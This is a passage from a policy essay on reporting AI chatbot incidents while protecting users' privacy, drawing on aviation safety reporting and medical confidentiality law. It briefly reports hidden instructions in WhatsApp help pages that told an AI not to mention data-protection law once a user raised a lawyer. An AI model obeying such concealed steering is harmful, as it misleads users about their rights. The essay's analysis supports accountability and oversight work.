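Counts can also leave the sealed system. Meta already exports numerical measurements from its servers, along with log messages that match an approved list. A provider could use the same method to report how often its self-harm filter intervened each day, without revealing the text of any chat. A sudden rise after an update would be a useful warning. The provider would have to avoid reporting counts for very small groups, since a count for one server over one minute might describe a single person.

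But a counter records only what somebody thought to count. In the earlier example of the man in Lyon, a count of the medical filter's interventions would have shown nothing wrong, because the filter did not account for how often he took the drug.

This leaves reports from users. Meta built a feature to let people check its privacy claims, and it could also help them report incidents. A WhatsApp user can turn on a record of what the phone sends to the sealed servers and export it as a file. The file contains the messages, replies, times and attestation data, which would help an investigator establish which software produced an answer. The user could send it to a regulator or a lawyer without asking Meta.

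The feature is off by default, which makes it much less useful after an incident, because few people will turn it on before something goes wrong. It also leaves out messages that are no longer available, so a file exported after an Incognito Chat had disappeared would presumably not contain the conversation. The signatures Meta describes cover the software but not the text, so an investigator could not rule out that the user had edited the transcript.

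Meta could fix most of this without reading any conversations. Its servers could sign each reply so that users could later prove what the chatbot wrote, and the phone could keep the conversation for 30 days unless the user deleted it. If the user died, relatives who could unlock the phone would find the conversation. A violent partner who could unlock the phone would also find it, so users would need an easy way to turn the storage off.

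### What the 38.3% figure shows

People may notice failures that software misses. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined hundreds of thousands of incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services between June 2020 and February 2024. People rather than monitors reported 38.3% of incidents, the figure that Sidhu and colleagues cite, compared with 13.7% in Microsoft's other cloud services.

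Users would not necessarily report 38.3% of harmful chats. The study covers only detected incidents, so we can't tell from it how many went unnoticed. The "people" also include Microsoft's engineers as well as its customers, and the engineers could see far more of the system than Meta's staff can see of a sealed chat.

The incidents were also mostly of a different kind. Among the most serious, which the researchers analysed in detail, about half involved slow or failing services, more than a third involved failures to deploy a model or other resources, and only 14.5% involved bad output. A business notices when its service stops working and has good reason to complain, whereas the man in Lyon did not know his schedule was wrong until he was in hospital.

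The study by Chen and colleagues suggests that filters and monitors alone are not enough. They write that users often report bad output, and they partly blame monitors that Microsoft had adapted from other kinds of service. Almost half of the AI services were still in development or preview, so monitoring may have improved since. The study also found that incidents reported by people took longer to fix, partly because automated alerts often come with diagnostic information. A complaint about a chat the provider cannot read might include only the user's recollection.

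Relying on users to report incidents has other weaknesses. Someone with delusions may think the chatbot is the only one telling the truth, and someone who has died cannot report anything. The provider may also discourage complaints. *WhatsApp's Hidden Notes Told AI Not to Recommend a Regulator* (Saltman, 2026) describes instructions in WhatsApp's help pages that human readers could not see. Some of them told an AI not to cite data protection law once a user had mentioned a lawyer. WhatsApp said that the instructions were meant for its support chatbot and that a bug had exposed them. They concerned privacy complaints, not harmful chats, but they are a good reason to let users send incident reports directly to an outside body, such as the AI Incident Database, which already accepts reports from the public.

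### What a sealed provider can no longer do

A provider that cannot read chats cannot review the ones its classifiers flag, so it cannot refer anyone to the police. If the Florida man who threatened to kill his ex-girlfriend had used Incognito Chat, Meta would have had nothing to tell the FBI. The woman had his threatening texts and could have gone to the police herself, but no intended victim in Tumbler Ridge is known to have had such a warning.

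Incidents also become much harder to reconstruct. A provider that cannot read conversations may never learn that its model was involved in an incident, so the European reporting deadline might never start. If the man in Lyon had used Incognito Chat, his daughter could have complained, but she would have had no screenshots unless he had taken them before the chat disappeared. Meta could not have confirmed or denied her account.

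Once the company had heard about the error, it could still test the same version of the chatbot on thousands of invented medicine lists and measure how often the model turned a weekly dose into a daily one. That might be enough to find and repair the fault, but it wouldn't show whether this man had typed "weekly" or how many other people had received a dangerous schedule.

A provider that cannot read conversations also cannot find patterns across accounts. It could not run the search that found 14 similar schedules in the Lyon example, or recognise a banned user from what she wrote on a new account. Even the methods that let researchers study conversations through anonymous summaries usually start from logs that the provider can read.

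### Does sealing let the company avoid knowing?

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, told the BBC that people's questions to an AI should stay private, but he worried that nobody would be accountable for the answers. If neither the user nor Meta can retrieve a chat, it may be impossible to find out whether the chat contributed to a death. The mother who is suing OpenAI over her daughter's suicide would have a much weaker case if the conversation had disappeared that night.

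MacRumors' *Meta AI App Gets 'Incognito Chat' as OpenAI Faces Lawsuits* (2026) covered the launch alongside the litigation over OpenAI's stored logs, a contrast that isn't entirely flattering to Meta. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of ignoring what it knew. Nobody could make that accusation against a company that had designed its system so that it couldn't read the conversations. Whatever Meta's motives were, Incognito Chat protects it from a kind of lawsuit that its competitors face.

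Defenders can reply that society already accepts providers that can't read private messages. WhatsApp can't read what two friends write to each other, and few people accuse it of avoiding knowledge of their crimes. But as Christakis points out, the provider of a chatbot is itself a party to the conversation. The comparison is therefore a much better defense of Meta not knowing what users say than of Meta not knowing what its own product says, though the two are hard to separate.

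A second reply is that readable logs have often failed to prevent harm, as at Tumbler Ridge. This is a fair point about referrals, but it is less convincing about learning from incidents, because without the logs nobody could now argue about what OpenAI should have done.

The best reply is probably that Incognito Chat is optional. Meta can still study ordinary conversations with Meta AI, and when it finds a fault, it can fix Incognito Chat too, at least where both use the same model. This would work well for an error like the one with methotrexate, which could happen to anyone, but less well for suicide and delusions. People are likely to take those subjects to Incognito Chat, so the chats Meta can read would contain fewer of the conversations that matter most.

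A legislature could also reduce the incentive to stay ignorant by holding a provider liable for what its chatbot does, whether or not the company knew about the particular conversation. Similarly, a car maker is responsible for faulty brakes even if it avoids learning about crashes. But the injured person would still have to prove what the chatbot wrote, so the rule would do little good unless users had a reliable copy of the conversation.

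### Models with no provider at all

People can also run a model on their own computers, so that no company receives the conversation. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assessed twenty ways to govern AI while people are using it and found that the basic technology for fifteen was already in commercial use. But the ratings assume a major commercial provider. Ansari treats models on consumer hardware as a gap in coverage, because measures that work through a provider are much less effective there.

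Nobody can count a local model's failures or receive complaints about them, and a user can retrain the model to remove its refusals. The developer may learn of a death only from the news. But the evidence may be better in one respect than with Incognito Chat, because many programs for running local models save conversations on the user's disk, where an investigator with access to the computer can find them.

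Local models also limit what a ban on sealed chatbots could achieve. Someone determined to keep a conversation from every company could run a model at home, but would then lose the filters and crisis line that a sealed service can still provide.

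## What aviation shows about confidential reporting

Outsiders often learn about an AI failure only because somebody decides to tell them, whether or not the provider can read its users' chats. Aviation has spent fifty years persuading people to report failures, and those who think incident reporting is compatible with confidentiality usually cite aviation first.

On 1 December 1974 the crew of TWA Flight 514, approaching Dulles airport near Washington, misunderstood an air traffic control clearance, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. Investigators found that another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and had narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). The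 Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, agreed to fund such a system, and NASA has run it as the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since April 1976.

In a 2026 article that Ansari summarises, Michael Chatzipanagiotis argues that the EU should apply aviation's lessons to AI by amending the AI Act to separate reporting from liability and have independent authorities investigate incidents. At present, providers investigate their own incidents and report them to bodies that can penalise the providers. Ansari adds that when the same people operate, regulate and investigate, operators tend to suppress reports and regulators tend to politicise them.

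### One pilot's report

Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former UN official, once flew through the corner of the restricted airspace around a busy Californian airport. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, he explains that another radio call had drowned out part of the controller's message, so he thought he had clearance to enter when the controller had told him to stay out. Nothing dramatic happened, but the same confusion could have caused a collision on another day, so he reported it to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS).

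A report like his goes through several steps:

1. The pilot describes the event on a form and gives a name and contact details on a separate strip.
2. An analyst with experience in aviation reads the report and may phone the pilot with questions.
3. NASA stamps the strip with the date and returns it to the pilot as proof of filing. It keeps no copy, so from then on it does not know who filed the report.
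4. The analyst removes any other details that could identify the people involved. The public version gives the month of the event, for instance, but not the day.
5. If the report reveals a hazard, NASA sends an alert to whoever can fix it. It also publishes many of the reports in an online database and a monthly newsletter.

ASRS protects reporters more than ordinary confidential reporting does, because NASA deletes their names and a court cannot order it to hand over a name it no longer has. The sealed chatbots of the previous section offer similar protection, but NASA can question the reporter before it deletes the name.

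NASA says ASRS usually receives over 10,000 reports a month and has received more than 2.3 million in total. In February 2026, it received 8,846, fewer than usual. Airline and air taxi pilots filed just over half of those, and air traffic controllers filed 3%. NASA issued 36 alerts that month, so most reports probably matter more as part of a pattern than individually.

The FAA tried collecting the reports itself in 1975. Within a year it handed the job to NASA because it recognised that people would not trust a programme run by the agency that could punish them, as AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* recounts. NASA knows a great deal about aviation and has no power over a pilot's licence.

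### What the pilot gets in return

ASRS offers pilots two kinds of legal protection. An FAA regulation bars the agency from using a report itself to discipline anyone, with exceptions for accidents and crimes. The FAA can still record a violation if it learns of the mistake another way, such as from the controller. But it waives the fine or suspension if the pilot filed the report within ten days and had no violation in the previous five years, and if the mistake was inadvertent and does not show that the pilot is unfit to fly.

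| Event | What NASA does with the report | Can the FAA punish the pilot? |
|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | Removes the pilot's identity | Not if the pilot meets the conditions |
| Deliberate violation that is not a crime | Removes the pilot's identity | Yes, using other evidence |
| Accident | Sends it, with the name, to accident investigators and the FAA | Yes |
| Crime | Sends it, with the name, to the Justice Department and the FAA | Yes |

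The waiver covers only inadvertent violations. In 1979 Lowell Ferguson, an airline captain, landed a Boeing 737 at the wrong town in Wyoming and later claimed the waiver. A federal appeals court rejected his claim in *Ferguson v. NTSB* (1982). The judges reasoned that knocking over a cup of coffee is inadvertent, but leaving the cup on the edge of a table is a choice, even if the person doesn't want the coffee to spill. Similarly, the waiver can cover a pilot who misreads an instrument but not one who decides not to check it.

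The aviation rule's distinction between inadvertent and deliberate violations would cause trouble for AI companies. A company chooses which tests to run before it releases a chatbot, and many failures follow from those choices. If it knew that long conversations weakened the chatbot's safeguards and released it without testing for this, a resulting failure would look more like a deliberate violation than an inadvertent one. Legislators who copied the aviation rule closely would therefore deny immunity in many of the cases where companies most wanted it.

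The waiver also doesn't stop victims from suing the pilot or the airline. A similar waiver for AI could spare a provider a regulator's fine without affecting the lawsuits over suicides and delusions.

### Europe's duty to report

ASRS is voluntary, but EU Regulation 376/2014 requires pilots, controllers, engineers and certain other aviation workers to report events that could pose a significant safety risk. They must report within 72 hours, usually to their employer, which then has another 72 hours to inform the national authority. If the employer finds an actual or potential risk, it must send the authority its preliminary analysis within 30 days of the worker's report and its final results normally within three months.

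The regulation protects these workers under its "just culture" principle. They should not face punishment for acts or decisions that fit their training and experience, but gross negligence, deliberate violations and destructive acts remain punishable. An employer may not penalise a worker because of a report, whether the worker filed it or is only mentioned in it. The national authority may not enter anyone's personal details in its database.

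The protection does not override national criminal law, so a prosecutor may still bring charges. The employer will also often know who reported, so the worker has to trust the employer to obey the rules. A pilot who reports to ASRS doesn't have to trust NASA in that way once NASA has returned the identification strip.

Pustozerova and colleagues want the AI Act to combine duty and leniency in the same way. But "just culture" mainly protects individual workers, while the AI Act's duty to report falls on companies. Copying it directly would keep OpenAI from punishing an engineer who reported her own mistake, but aviation's treatment of pilots doesn't settle whether OpenAI itself should escape a fine.

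### The microphone in the cockpit

A cockpit voice recording is a closer parallel to a chat log than an ASRS report is. The recorder captures whatever the crew say, including gossip, complaints about the airline and sometimes their last words, whereas ASRS and Regulation 376/2014 deal with what people write in a report.

Under American law, accident investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) may hear the whole cockpit recording but may not release the audio. They publish a transcript of only the parts they consider relevant to the accident. Someone suing over the crash cannot normally obtain the rest. A judge must first examine the material in private, and may release it only if that person could not get a fair trial without it. The judge must then restrict its use to the case.

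Most other countries follow Annex 13, the international standard for accident investigation set by the UN's aviation agency, ICAO. Under Annex 13, the sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. The standard also protects cockpit recordings, witness statements and private medical information. A country may use them for another purpose, such as a prosecution, only if its designated authority decides that the benefit outweighs the likely harm to future investigations.

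These rules offer a good model for chat logs. An investigator could read the whole conversation but publish only the passages that explain the failure, and a litigant who wanted more would have to convince a judge. Most users would have more protection than they do now, and investigators would not have to rely on a company's paraphrase.

But aviation also limits the loss of privacy by recording little and erasing it quickly. Many cockpit recorders keep only the last two hours, so evidence can be lost. When a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in January 2024, the recorder kept running after the landing and overwrote its recording of the event. Congress responded that year by requiring 25-hour recorders, which pilots' unions had been wary of for privacy reasons. A ChatGPT account can hold years of conversations, so the same access rules would expose far more of a user's life.

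### When courts had to choose

In August 2015 a vintage jet crashed at an air show in Shoreham, England, killing eleven men. The police asked the High Court for cockpit video and the pilot's statements to accident investigators. In 2016 the court released the video but not the statements, reasoning that people would stop speaking frankly to investigators if the police could obtain what they said. It treated the video differently partly because the cameras had been installed for leisure and commercial reasons rather than for safety. A jury acquitted the pilot of manslaughter in 2019.

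In 2015, a Scottish judge ordered investigators to give prosecutors the cockpit voice recording from a helicopter that had crashed off Shetland two years earlier, killing four passengers. The pilots' union had objected.

American airlines have had trouble keeping the reports they hold confidential. Many run their own reporting schemes, called Aviation Safety Action Programs, alongside ASRS. A committee from the airline, the FAA and usually the union reviews each report. In 2006 a Comair jet took off from the wrong runway in Lexington, Kentucky, and crashed, killing 49 people. The families' lawyers asked for reports that Comair's pilots had filed, and in 2008 a federal court refused to recognise a privilege for them. The law that kept such reports confidential applied to the FAA but did not cover the airline's own copies.

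The British cases suggest that judges protect what people tell investigators more firmly than what a machine records. Chatbot users would then get the weaker protection, because their logs are recordings that a company makes for commercial reasons. The Comair case suggests that even if OpenAI sent a log to a confidential reporting body, a court could still demand the original from OpenAI. A confidential scheme for AI would therefore need a law that also protected the provider's copy, at least from litigants unconnected with the user.

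### Does protection bring in more reports?

Danish air traffic controllers used to risk punishment if they reported their own mistakes. In 2001 a new law gave them confidentiality and immunity for honest errors, and their reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. A rise in mistakes is unlikely to explain such a large increase. But the same law made it an offence not to report, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from the protection and how much from the threat of punishment for staying silent.

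There is also some evidence that protected schemes uncover events that nobody else would have known about. The Air Charter Safety Foundation (2026) received 760 reports from its members in the first half of 2026 under an Aviation Safety Action Program. Of these, 703 (about 92%) were "sole-source", meaning the FAA had no other way of learning about the event. This shows how little a regulator might see if it relied on what it could detect itself, though it doesn't prove that the protection was responsible for the reports, because some people would have reported anyway.

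Voluntary reports are much less useful for measuring how safe flying is. People choose whether to file, and pilots have an extra reason to file if they suspect that a controller noticed their mistake. Controllers have their own reporting programme, so their 3% share of ASRS reports doesn't mean they see few problems. NASA also doesn't verify the reports, according to its *ASRS Database Online*.

The main weakness of confidential reporting is that nobody knows how many events go unreported. The Air Charter Safety Foundation's monthly total of reports fell from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June, according to AINonline (2025). The foundation suggested that flying might have become safer or that the winter weather had passed, but warned that employees might have reported less. It couldn't tell which explanation was right from the number of reports alone.

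Researchers can occasionally estimate what share of incidents gets reported. Wei and Heim cite a study which estimated that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife were reported to the FAA. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. However, bird strikes often leave physical evidence, unlike misunderstood radio calls, and a chatbot's bad advice leaves evidence only if someone keeps the conversation.

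Commercial flying has become much safer since the 1970s, and *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) attributes much of the progress to shared incident databases. The databases probably helped. NASA says ASRS contributed to several reforms, including the "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans unnecessary conversation during critical phases of flight. But aircraft, training and collision-warning equipment improved over the same period, and NASA accepts that nobody can know how many accidents the reports prevented.

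### Why one system rarely does both jobs

Aviation still holds people and companies accountable, but mostly outside its confidential reporting system. NASA collects confidential reports, the NTSB investigates accidents but cannot punish anyone, and the FAA enforces the rules. Courts decide who pays the victims.

Wei and Heim compared nine American industries and found a similar separation, with few systems serving both learning and accountability. Regulators usually ran the compulsory systems for companies, while agencies without regulatory powers tended to run non-punitive ones. Wei and Heim call ASRS the "gold standard" for voluntary systems outside a regulator's control. They suggest that governments with both aims may need several single-purpose systems.

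Fear of punishment is only part of the reason. A regulator may not want many reports, since a large number could suggest that it is doing its job badly. NASA has less to worry about there, because nobody blames it for pilots' mistakes.

Regulators can still receive some reports under this separation. Wei and Heim cite evidence that products become safer when the public can report problems to a regulator, especially one that can act on them. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, recommend "adverse event reporting" for AI partly because it would show where regulators' existing powers are adequate and where they need new ones. ASRS could not easily serve these purposes, since the FAA cannot build a case on its reports. The public can reasonably expect a regulator to be able to act on reports of AI incidents, and a scheme modelled only on ASRS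 would not allow that. The AI Act's compulsory reports should therefore probably continue alongside any confidential channel.

### The AI industry's first attempt

The AI industry is trying to copy ASRS. In August 2026 the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) named ASRS as an example for the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a proposed scheme for security incidents involving AI. Contributors from companies including Cisco, Nvidia and Hugging Face wrote the draft, which is open for public comment. The alliance behind the proposal has more than 120 member organisations, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026).

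Members of SAFE would report incidents in which an AI system broke into someone else's system or exposed confidential information, as well as certain near misses. They would have four business days to send a confidential first report and 90 days to explain what they had fixed. They would also have to preserve the evidence, including prompts, the agent's actions and any credentials it used. A company would have to report an incident even if its model had acted as if it were in a simulation.

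SAFE lacks two of the features that made ASRS work. It offers no legal immunity, although a security executive at Nvidia told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" from companies. That is encouraging, but supporting a draft is easy for a company that has nothing embarrassing to report yet. SAFE also has no equivalent of NASA. The Linux Foundation wants independent governance, so that no single company or part of the industry controls the findings, but government agencies could take part only as "non-controlling observers".

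Accascina thinks SAFE needs public institutions to help define incidents and distribute the lessons. He would keep the reports confidential and publish the lessons by default, without letting the company involved decide alone whether publication was safe. This seems right, and it is close to what ASRS already does. If the lessons stay within SAFE, its members could learn from an incident while a small developer outside the group repeats it, much as TWA's pilots repeated another airline's mistake.

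Justin Philip Flores, a reader who commented on Accascina's article, raised a more fundamental problem with applying the aviation model to AI. Air traffic controllers can see many violations without a report, so pilots have good reason to come forward before someone else reports them. An AI oversight body can't observe companies in the same way and depends much more on what they choose to disclose. Immunity may therefore encourage less reporting than it does in aviation, because a company that stays silent has less to fear. Accascina replied only that SAFE would at least provide a common record. Random audits would probably do more to push companies to report.

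### The user as a passenger

The pilot is most like an engineer at an AI company, who knows what went wrong and may fear the consequences of saying so. The company is more like the airline. The chatbot user is like a passenger, except that the record of an incident contains the user's private words.

ASRS was not designed for someone like the man in Lyon who took methotrexate every day. He has done nothing that requires immunity, but he needs the company and the investigator to keep quiet about his illness. The most useful part of ASRS for him is that analysts remove the identifying details of everyone involved, including people who never filed a report.

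The cockpit voice recorder rules cover people who did not choose to report, so they fit AI users better than voluntary reporting rules do. But pilots accept the microphone as part of a licensed job, and they have unions to argue for limits on how the recordings are used. Most chatbot users have no such union and aren't trained to know what a log contains.

Justin Boitano, an Nvidia executive, told Axios that the software around an AI agent, which can monitor everything the agent does, is its "flight recorder". An airliner has two recorders, one for technical data such as speed and altitude, which investigators can publish fairly freely, and one for voices, which the law protects much more strictly. A provider could divide its records in the same way, treating the model's version, settings and filter scores as technical data and the conversation as voice. The division would be less clear,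 because users control a chatbot by typing to it, so investigators couldn't study those inputs without reading the conversation.

Users could also report incidents themselves. Gizmodo published a proposal for a button in every AI product that would send a bad answer to both the company and an independent safety body. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) describes FLARE-AI, which lets anyone report a flaw and aims to send the report to every organisation that needs to know. FLARE-AI is still a demonstration, and only a few organisations receive its reports. Both ideas suit the aviation model well because users decide whether to share their own words, but they have the weaknesses of any scheme that relies on users to come forward.

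Pilots also have their own safety as a reason to report hazards, which AI engineers usually lack. A pilot who reports a confusing approach may have to fly it again next week, while an engineer who reports a dangerous medicine schedule is protecting strangers. Confidentiality and immunity can remove reasons to stay silent, but they can't supply this motive. An AI scheme may therefore need a legal duty to report, even though American aviation could rely on voluntary reports.

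### What would settle the question for AI

The share of incidents that companies report is a better measure of whether protection works than the number of reports, because AI use is growing so quickly. Estimating that share requires a second source of information. Suppose an independent auditor finds 50 incidents in one year, and companies had already reported 30 of them to the confidential scheme. The reporting rate is about 60%. If the scheme received 60 reports in total, there were probably about 100 incidents.

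The next year, the scheme receives 90 reports, up by half. The auditor finds 60 incidents, of which companies had reported 27, or 45%, so the reporting rate has fallen by a quarter. At that rate, 90 reports imply about 200 incidents in total.

This method assumes that the company is no more likely to have reported the incidents the auditor finds than any others. In practice, both would probably notice the most obvious failures, which would make the reporting rate look too high. The auditor should therefore search a random sample of records instead of following up complaints, and should compare minor and serious incidents separately. Someone would have to read users' conversations to do this, so measuring the scheme would also reduce users' privacy.

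To test whether protection itself makes a difference, a regulator could introduce it at some companies a year before others, while keeping the duty to report the same for all. This would avoid the confusion in the Danish evidence. If the reporting rate rose only at the protected companies, there would be a good case for extending the protection. The regulator should also check whether the additional reports led to repairs and whether the same failures came back, since companies could easily fill a confidential database with trivial mistakes. If neither the reporting rate nor the repairs improved, giving up the penalties would be hard to justify.

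## How medicine combines patient confidentiality with mandatory reporting

American doctors who diagnose tuberculosis must tell the health department. In most states they must tell the police about a gunshot wound, and a hospital must tell the manufacturer if a pacemaker seriously injures a patient. Auditors read patients' charts to check that the hospital did the work it billed for. These disclosures can coexist with a doctor's duty of confidentiality because each recipient gets information under a different rule, with its own limits. Medicine has had to work out rules for the person a report is about, who is in much the same position as a chatbot user, while aviation's rules mostly protect the person who files the report.

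### What HIPAA allows

The main American rule on medical privacy comes from the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA). It applies to health insurers, most doctors, hospitals and pharmacies, and the companies that process records for them. It doesn't apply to the provider of an ordinary consumer chatbot, so it protects what a patient tells her doctor about her drinking but not what she tells ChatGPT.

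A hospital may use patient records for treatment, billing and its own operations. For most other purposes, it needs the patient's written permission or one of the exceptions in eCFR's *Uses and disclosures for which an authorization or opportunity to agree*, the online text of the federal privacy rule as of August 2026. These exceptions permit disclosure but don't require it. The duty to report a disease or a wound comes from another law, usually a state's.

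Under the public health exception, a hospital may give a patient's name and diagnosis to an agency legally authorised to collect this information to control disease or injury. It may also report suspected child abuse to a body with legal authority to receive such reports. *Public Health*, guidance from the Department of Health and Human Services, gives a local social services department as an example. The main limit is the recipient's legal authority, and the hospital doesn't have to predict what the patient will do.

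The health oversight exception covers audits, inspections, licensing and investigations of the health system. It doesn't cover an investigation of the patient, unless it concerns the patient's own health care or a claim for health-related benefits. A hospital can therefore show an inspector the charts of a careless surgeon's patients, but it can't use this exception to help the inspector investigate one of those patients for an unrelated burglary.

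The police can get medical records with a warrant, a court order or a grand jury subpoena. They can also use an administrative demand that no judge has approved, but only if the information is relevant, the request is specific, and de-identified information would not be enough. To identify or find a suspect, they can ask a hospital without a legal demand, but the hospital may then disclose only a short list of facts, such as name, address, blood type and type of injury, and not DNA or dental records. Patients have less protection here than ChatGPT users, because American police normally need a subpoena to get a user's account details.

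The fourth exception allows a hospital to disclose information when it believes in good faith that doing so is necessary to prevent or lessen a "serious and imminent" threat. The information must go to someone who can reasonably help prevent or lessen the threat, including the intended victim, so a therapist with a duty to warn under *Tarasoff* can usually comply without breaking HIPAA. A related exception lets a hospital tell the police about a patient who admits taking part in a violent crime, but not if the patient said so in therapy or while requesting it. HIPAA treats a plan differently from a confession because someone can still stop the plan.

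For chatbots, that distinction would let OpenAI warn the police about a user who planned to kill his ex-girlfriend without having to report everyone who confessed to an old assault while asking for help. But someone would have to decide whether a user was asking for help, because a chat has no appointment or consulting room to make that clear.

HIPAA also generally limits a disclosure to the "minimum necessary", but J. J. Keller's *Uses and disclosures of protected health information* shows that this limit doesn't apply to disclosures that another law requires. The hospital must then disclose only what that law requires, so a badly drafted reporting form can undo much of the protection. This is another reason to remove the "initial reporter" field from the European Commission's first report on AI incidents.

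### A drug report without a name

HIPAA lets a hospital give identifiable patient information to the manufacturer of a drug or medical device so the company can report side effects, trace faulty products or run a recall. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then keeps most patients' names out of the reports it receives.

Doctors and patients can report problems voluntarily through MedWatch, which Wei and Heim describe as one system with different formats for different groups. Reporting is mandatory for companies, and a drug manufacturer has 15 days to report a reaction that is both serious and missing from the drug's label. If a medical device may have caused a death, the hospital has ten working days to report it to both the FDA and the manufacturer. Reports of serious injuries normally go only to the manufacturer.

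The MedWatch form has a field for a patient identifier, where the FDA tells people to enter initials or a code instead of a name. Whoever files the report keeps a record of which patient the identifier refers to. If the FDA has a question, it quotes the identifier, and that person looks up the patient. Under 21 CFR 314.80, drug manufacturers should likewise replace patients' names and addresses with a code in their reports to the FDA.

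Suppose the Lyon case had happened in Ohio, and a misprinted pharmacy label, not a chatbot, had led the man to take methotrexate every day. The report might call him "K-417" and give his age, sex and weight, the doses and dates, his blood counts, his kidney function and his other medicines. That would give the investigator in the earlier example most of what she wanted to know without revealing who he was.

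The form also asks for the reporter's name and address. In medicine this usually does little harm, since the reporter is often a doctor or pharmacist with many patients. When patients report their own side effects, the FDA learns their names, but its rules forbid it to publish them. Reports about chatbots will more often come from the user or a relative, so the same field would identify the user much more often.

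Drug reports are also easier to make anonymous because most of the evidence can be recorded in standard fields. A blood count, for example, can be interpreted without knowing whose it is. In the suicide and delusion cases, the evidence is the conversation itself, and a code cannot replace a user's account of her marriage. The FDA's method therefore works best for failures like the dosing error.

Sometimes a company needs to know who has its product, for instance to warn people with a faulty implant. This is easier for chatbot providers. In the Lyon example, the company could have written directly to the users who received the other 14 dangerous schedules, without giving the regulator their names.

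### The hospital's own analysis

After an accident, a hospital needs its staff to write frankly about what went wrong, but the patient's lawyers will want to read what they write. Congress tried to address this in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. A hospital can send its analysis to a patient safety organisation, an outside body that collects these analyses from many hospitals and looks for lessons. The Act keeps the analysis out of lawsuits. It doesn't cover the patient's medical record, or information that the hospital collected or keeps separately.

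The Kentucky Supreme Court's *Marietta Gelanie Jones v. William Anthony Kitchen* (2025) shows how hard that line can be to draw. In May 2022, Marietta Jones fell in a Paducah hospital while being treated for symptoms of liver disease. A caregiver was with her, but Jones couldn't remember the fall because her illness had left her in an altered mental state. The next day, staff found that she had broken her hip. Her medical record contained nothing about where or how she fell. When she sued, the hospital refused to hand over an eight-page incident report from the day of the fall and a 40-page analysis of its causes.

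The trial judge ordered the hospital to produce the incident report and the factual parts of the analysis, since Jones had no other written account. The Kentucky Supreme Court agreed about the incident report. The state requires hospitals to track incidents, so the hospital would have had to write the report anyway. But the court held that the Act protected the whole analysis, including its facts. Jones could still question the caregiver under oath.

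The same court had ruled similarly on state-required reports in an earlier case. The surgeons' lawyers argued in the *Tibbs petition* (2015) that the federal privilege overrides state reporting laws, and that Kentucky was letting state law nullify it. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2016. That year, HHS issued guidance that the privilege does not cover anything a hospital prepares to meet a government reporting duty. The Kentucky court relied on this guidance in Jones's case.

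Pennsylvania's Superior Court has drawn roughly the same distinction. According to Weber Gallagher's *Pennsylvania Superior Court Affirms PSQIA Privilege, Limits MCARE Protection in Boyle Decision*, the court ordered a hospital to disclose a report written to comply with state law but upheld the federal privilege for other safety documents. A partly dissenting judge objected to relying on a hospital employee's sworn statement about which documents qualify for the privilege, because a hospital's own view is self-serving. That objection seems right, and a judge can check such a claim by reading the documents in private, as the trial judge did in Kentucky.

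The privilege protects the hospital and its staff rather than the patient. Its supporters argue, as supporters of aviation's "just culture" do, that staff report more when they have less to fear. Iowa's Supreme Court accepted this reasoning when it protected a hospital's internal error report, as the American Medical Association's *Iowa’s highest court says error-reporting document is confidential* explains.

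A similar law for AI would protect OpenAI's analysis of why a safeguard failed but not the chat log. This might work better than it does in hospitals, because a chat log records every word of the conversation. Jones lost something important because nobody had recorded her fall in her chart. If users and their families had a right to the log, they could do without the company's analysis more easily than she could.

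Europe's code of practice requires companies to include a root-cause analysis in the incident report itself, but under the American hospital model, a document written to meet a reporting duty gets no protection. Legislators who want the analysis to be both reported and protected would have to say expressly that the regulator may read it but litigants may not. Otherwise companies will have a strong incentive to keep the mandatory analysis short and put the frank version somewhere else.

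### Addiction records

The closest model for chat logs is probably 42 CFR Part 2, the federal regulation on addiction treatment records. Patients in these programmes often have to admit to crimes, such as possessing heroin, and outsiders still need to check that the clinics are treating them properly. Under the regulation, treatment should not leave a patient "more vulnerable by reason of the availability of their record" than someone who never sought help (eCFR, *Confidentiality of Substance Use Disorder Patient Records*, 2025).

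HHS changed Part 2 substantially in 2024, and clinics had to comply by 16 February 2026. The changes made records easier to share for medical care and harder to use against patients. A patient can now sign one consent for all future treatment, payment and health care operations. Recipients covered by HIPAA may then pass the records on under HIPAA's looser rules, but not for use in proceedings against the patient. According to the Network for Public Health Law's *Summary of 42 CFR Part 2 Confidentiality of Substance Use Disorder Patient* (2024), the restriction on using records against patients previously applied only to criminal proceedings. It now also covers civil, administrative and legislative proceedings, unless the patient consents or a court makes a special order.

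Different people can get the records on different terms:

| Who wants the record | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| Auditor or regulator of the clinic | Must agree in writing to limits on use. For audits required by law, agencies may also see names if de-identified records won't do |
| Researcher | Must meet federal privacy or research-ethics rules and publish only de-identified totals |
| Public health authority | Gets de-identified records only |
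| FDA | Medical staff must have reason to believe a product error threatens someone's health, and may use names only to warn patients or their doctors |
| Someone suing in a civil case | Needs a court order. The patient gets notice, other sources must be inadequate, and the need must outweigh the harm |
| Prosecutor investigating the patient | Needs a court order, which requires an extremely serious crime as well as similar tests of need and harm |

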